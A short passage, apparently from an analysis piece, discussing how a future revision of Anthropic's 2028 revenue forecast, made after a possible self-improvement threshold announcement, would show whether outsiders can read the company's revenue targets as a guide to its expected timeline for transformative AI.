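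The next revision of the 2028 forecast could help separate these explanations. If Anthropic announces that a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold and, though sales haven't changed, raises the forecast sharply, its managers probably expect greater capability to bring in more revenue. If they don't change the forecast, outsiders should stop using Anthropic's revenue targets to estimate how soon it expects transformative AI.
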